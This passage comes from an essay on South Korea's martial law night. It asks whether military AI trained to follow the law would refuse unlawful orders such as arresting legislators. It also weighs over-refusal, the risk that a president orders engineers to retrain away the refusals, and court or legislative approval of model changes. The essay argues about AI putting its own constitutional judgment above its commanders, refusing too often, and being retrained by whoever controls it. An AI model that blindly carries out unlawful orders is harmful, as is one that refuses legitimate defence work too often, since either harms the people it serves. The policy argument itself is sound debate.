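But someone has to decide what the law is. Yoon still argues that declaring martial law was not an insurrection, and the Constitutional Court took four months to remove him, while the machines would have had to decide within minutes. The military decree had banned the Assembly from meeting, and the police chief's order was to arrest legislators for violating it. A system that applied the latest official rule would have helped to arrest them.

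A better AI system would put the constitution first. Ryu and the counterintelligence lawyers did this on the night, so there is some hope that an AI system could too. But if the defence ministry supplied the legal advice, the system would depend heavily on the ministry's lawyers, and prosecutors have charged its legal director at the time with failing to give the necessary advice about martial law. The system would also depend on what people told it. If an officer described the operation as a counter-terrorism drill, it might have no way to check.

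An AI system that refused too often would also be dangerous, because a commander needs to know that a defence system will work in a real attack. The Pentagon used a similar argument against the restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude.

The hardest problem is who can retrain the system. A president who can order engineers to remove its refusal to follow unlawful orders does not need to persuade thousands of soldiers, and the change would reach every copy at once. Law-following machines are so strong against an unlawful order because they all behave the same way, but this also means that none would hold back after such a change.

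A legislature could require that it or a court approve any change to what military AI will refuse to do, and could have independent inspectors check which version the army is running. An engineer who refused to install an unapproved version on the night of a coup would then be in much the same position as the colonel who kept the helicopters waiting, although a president who planned ahead would have months to find an engineer who would install it.
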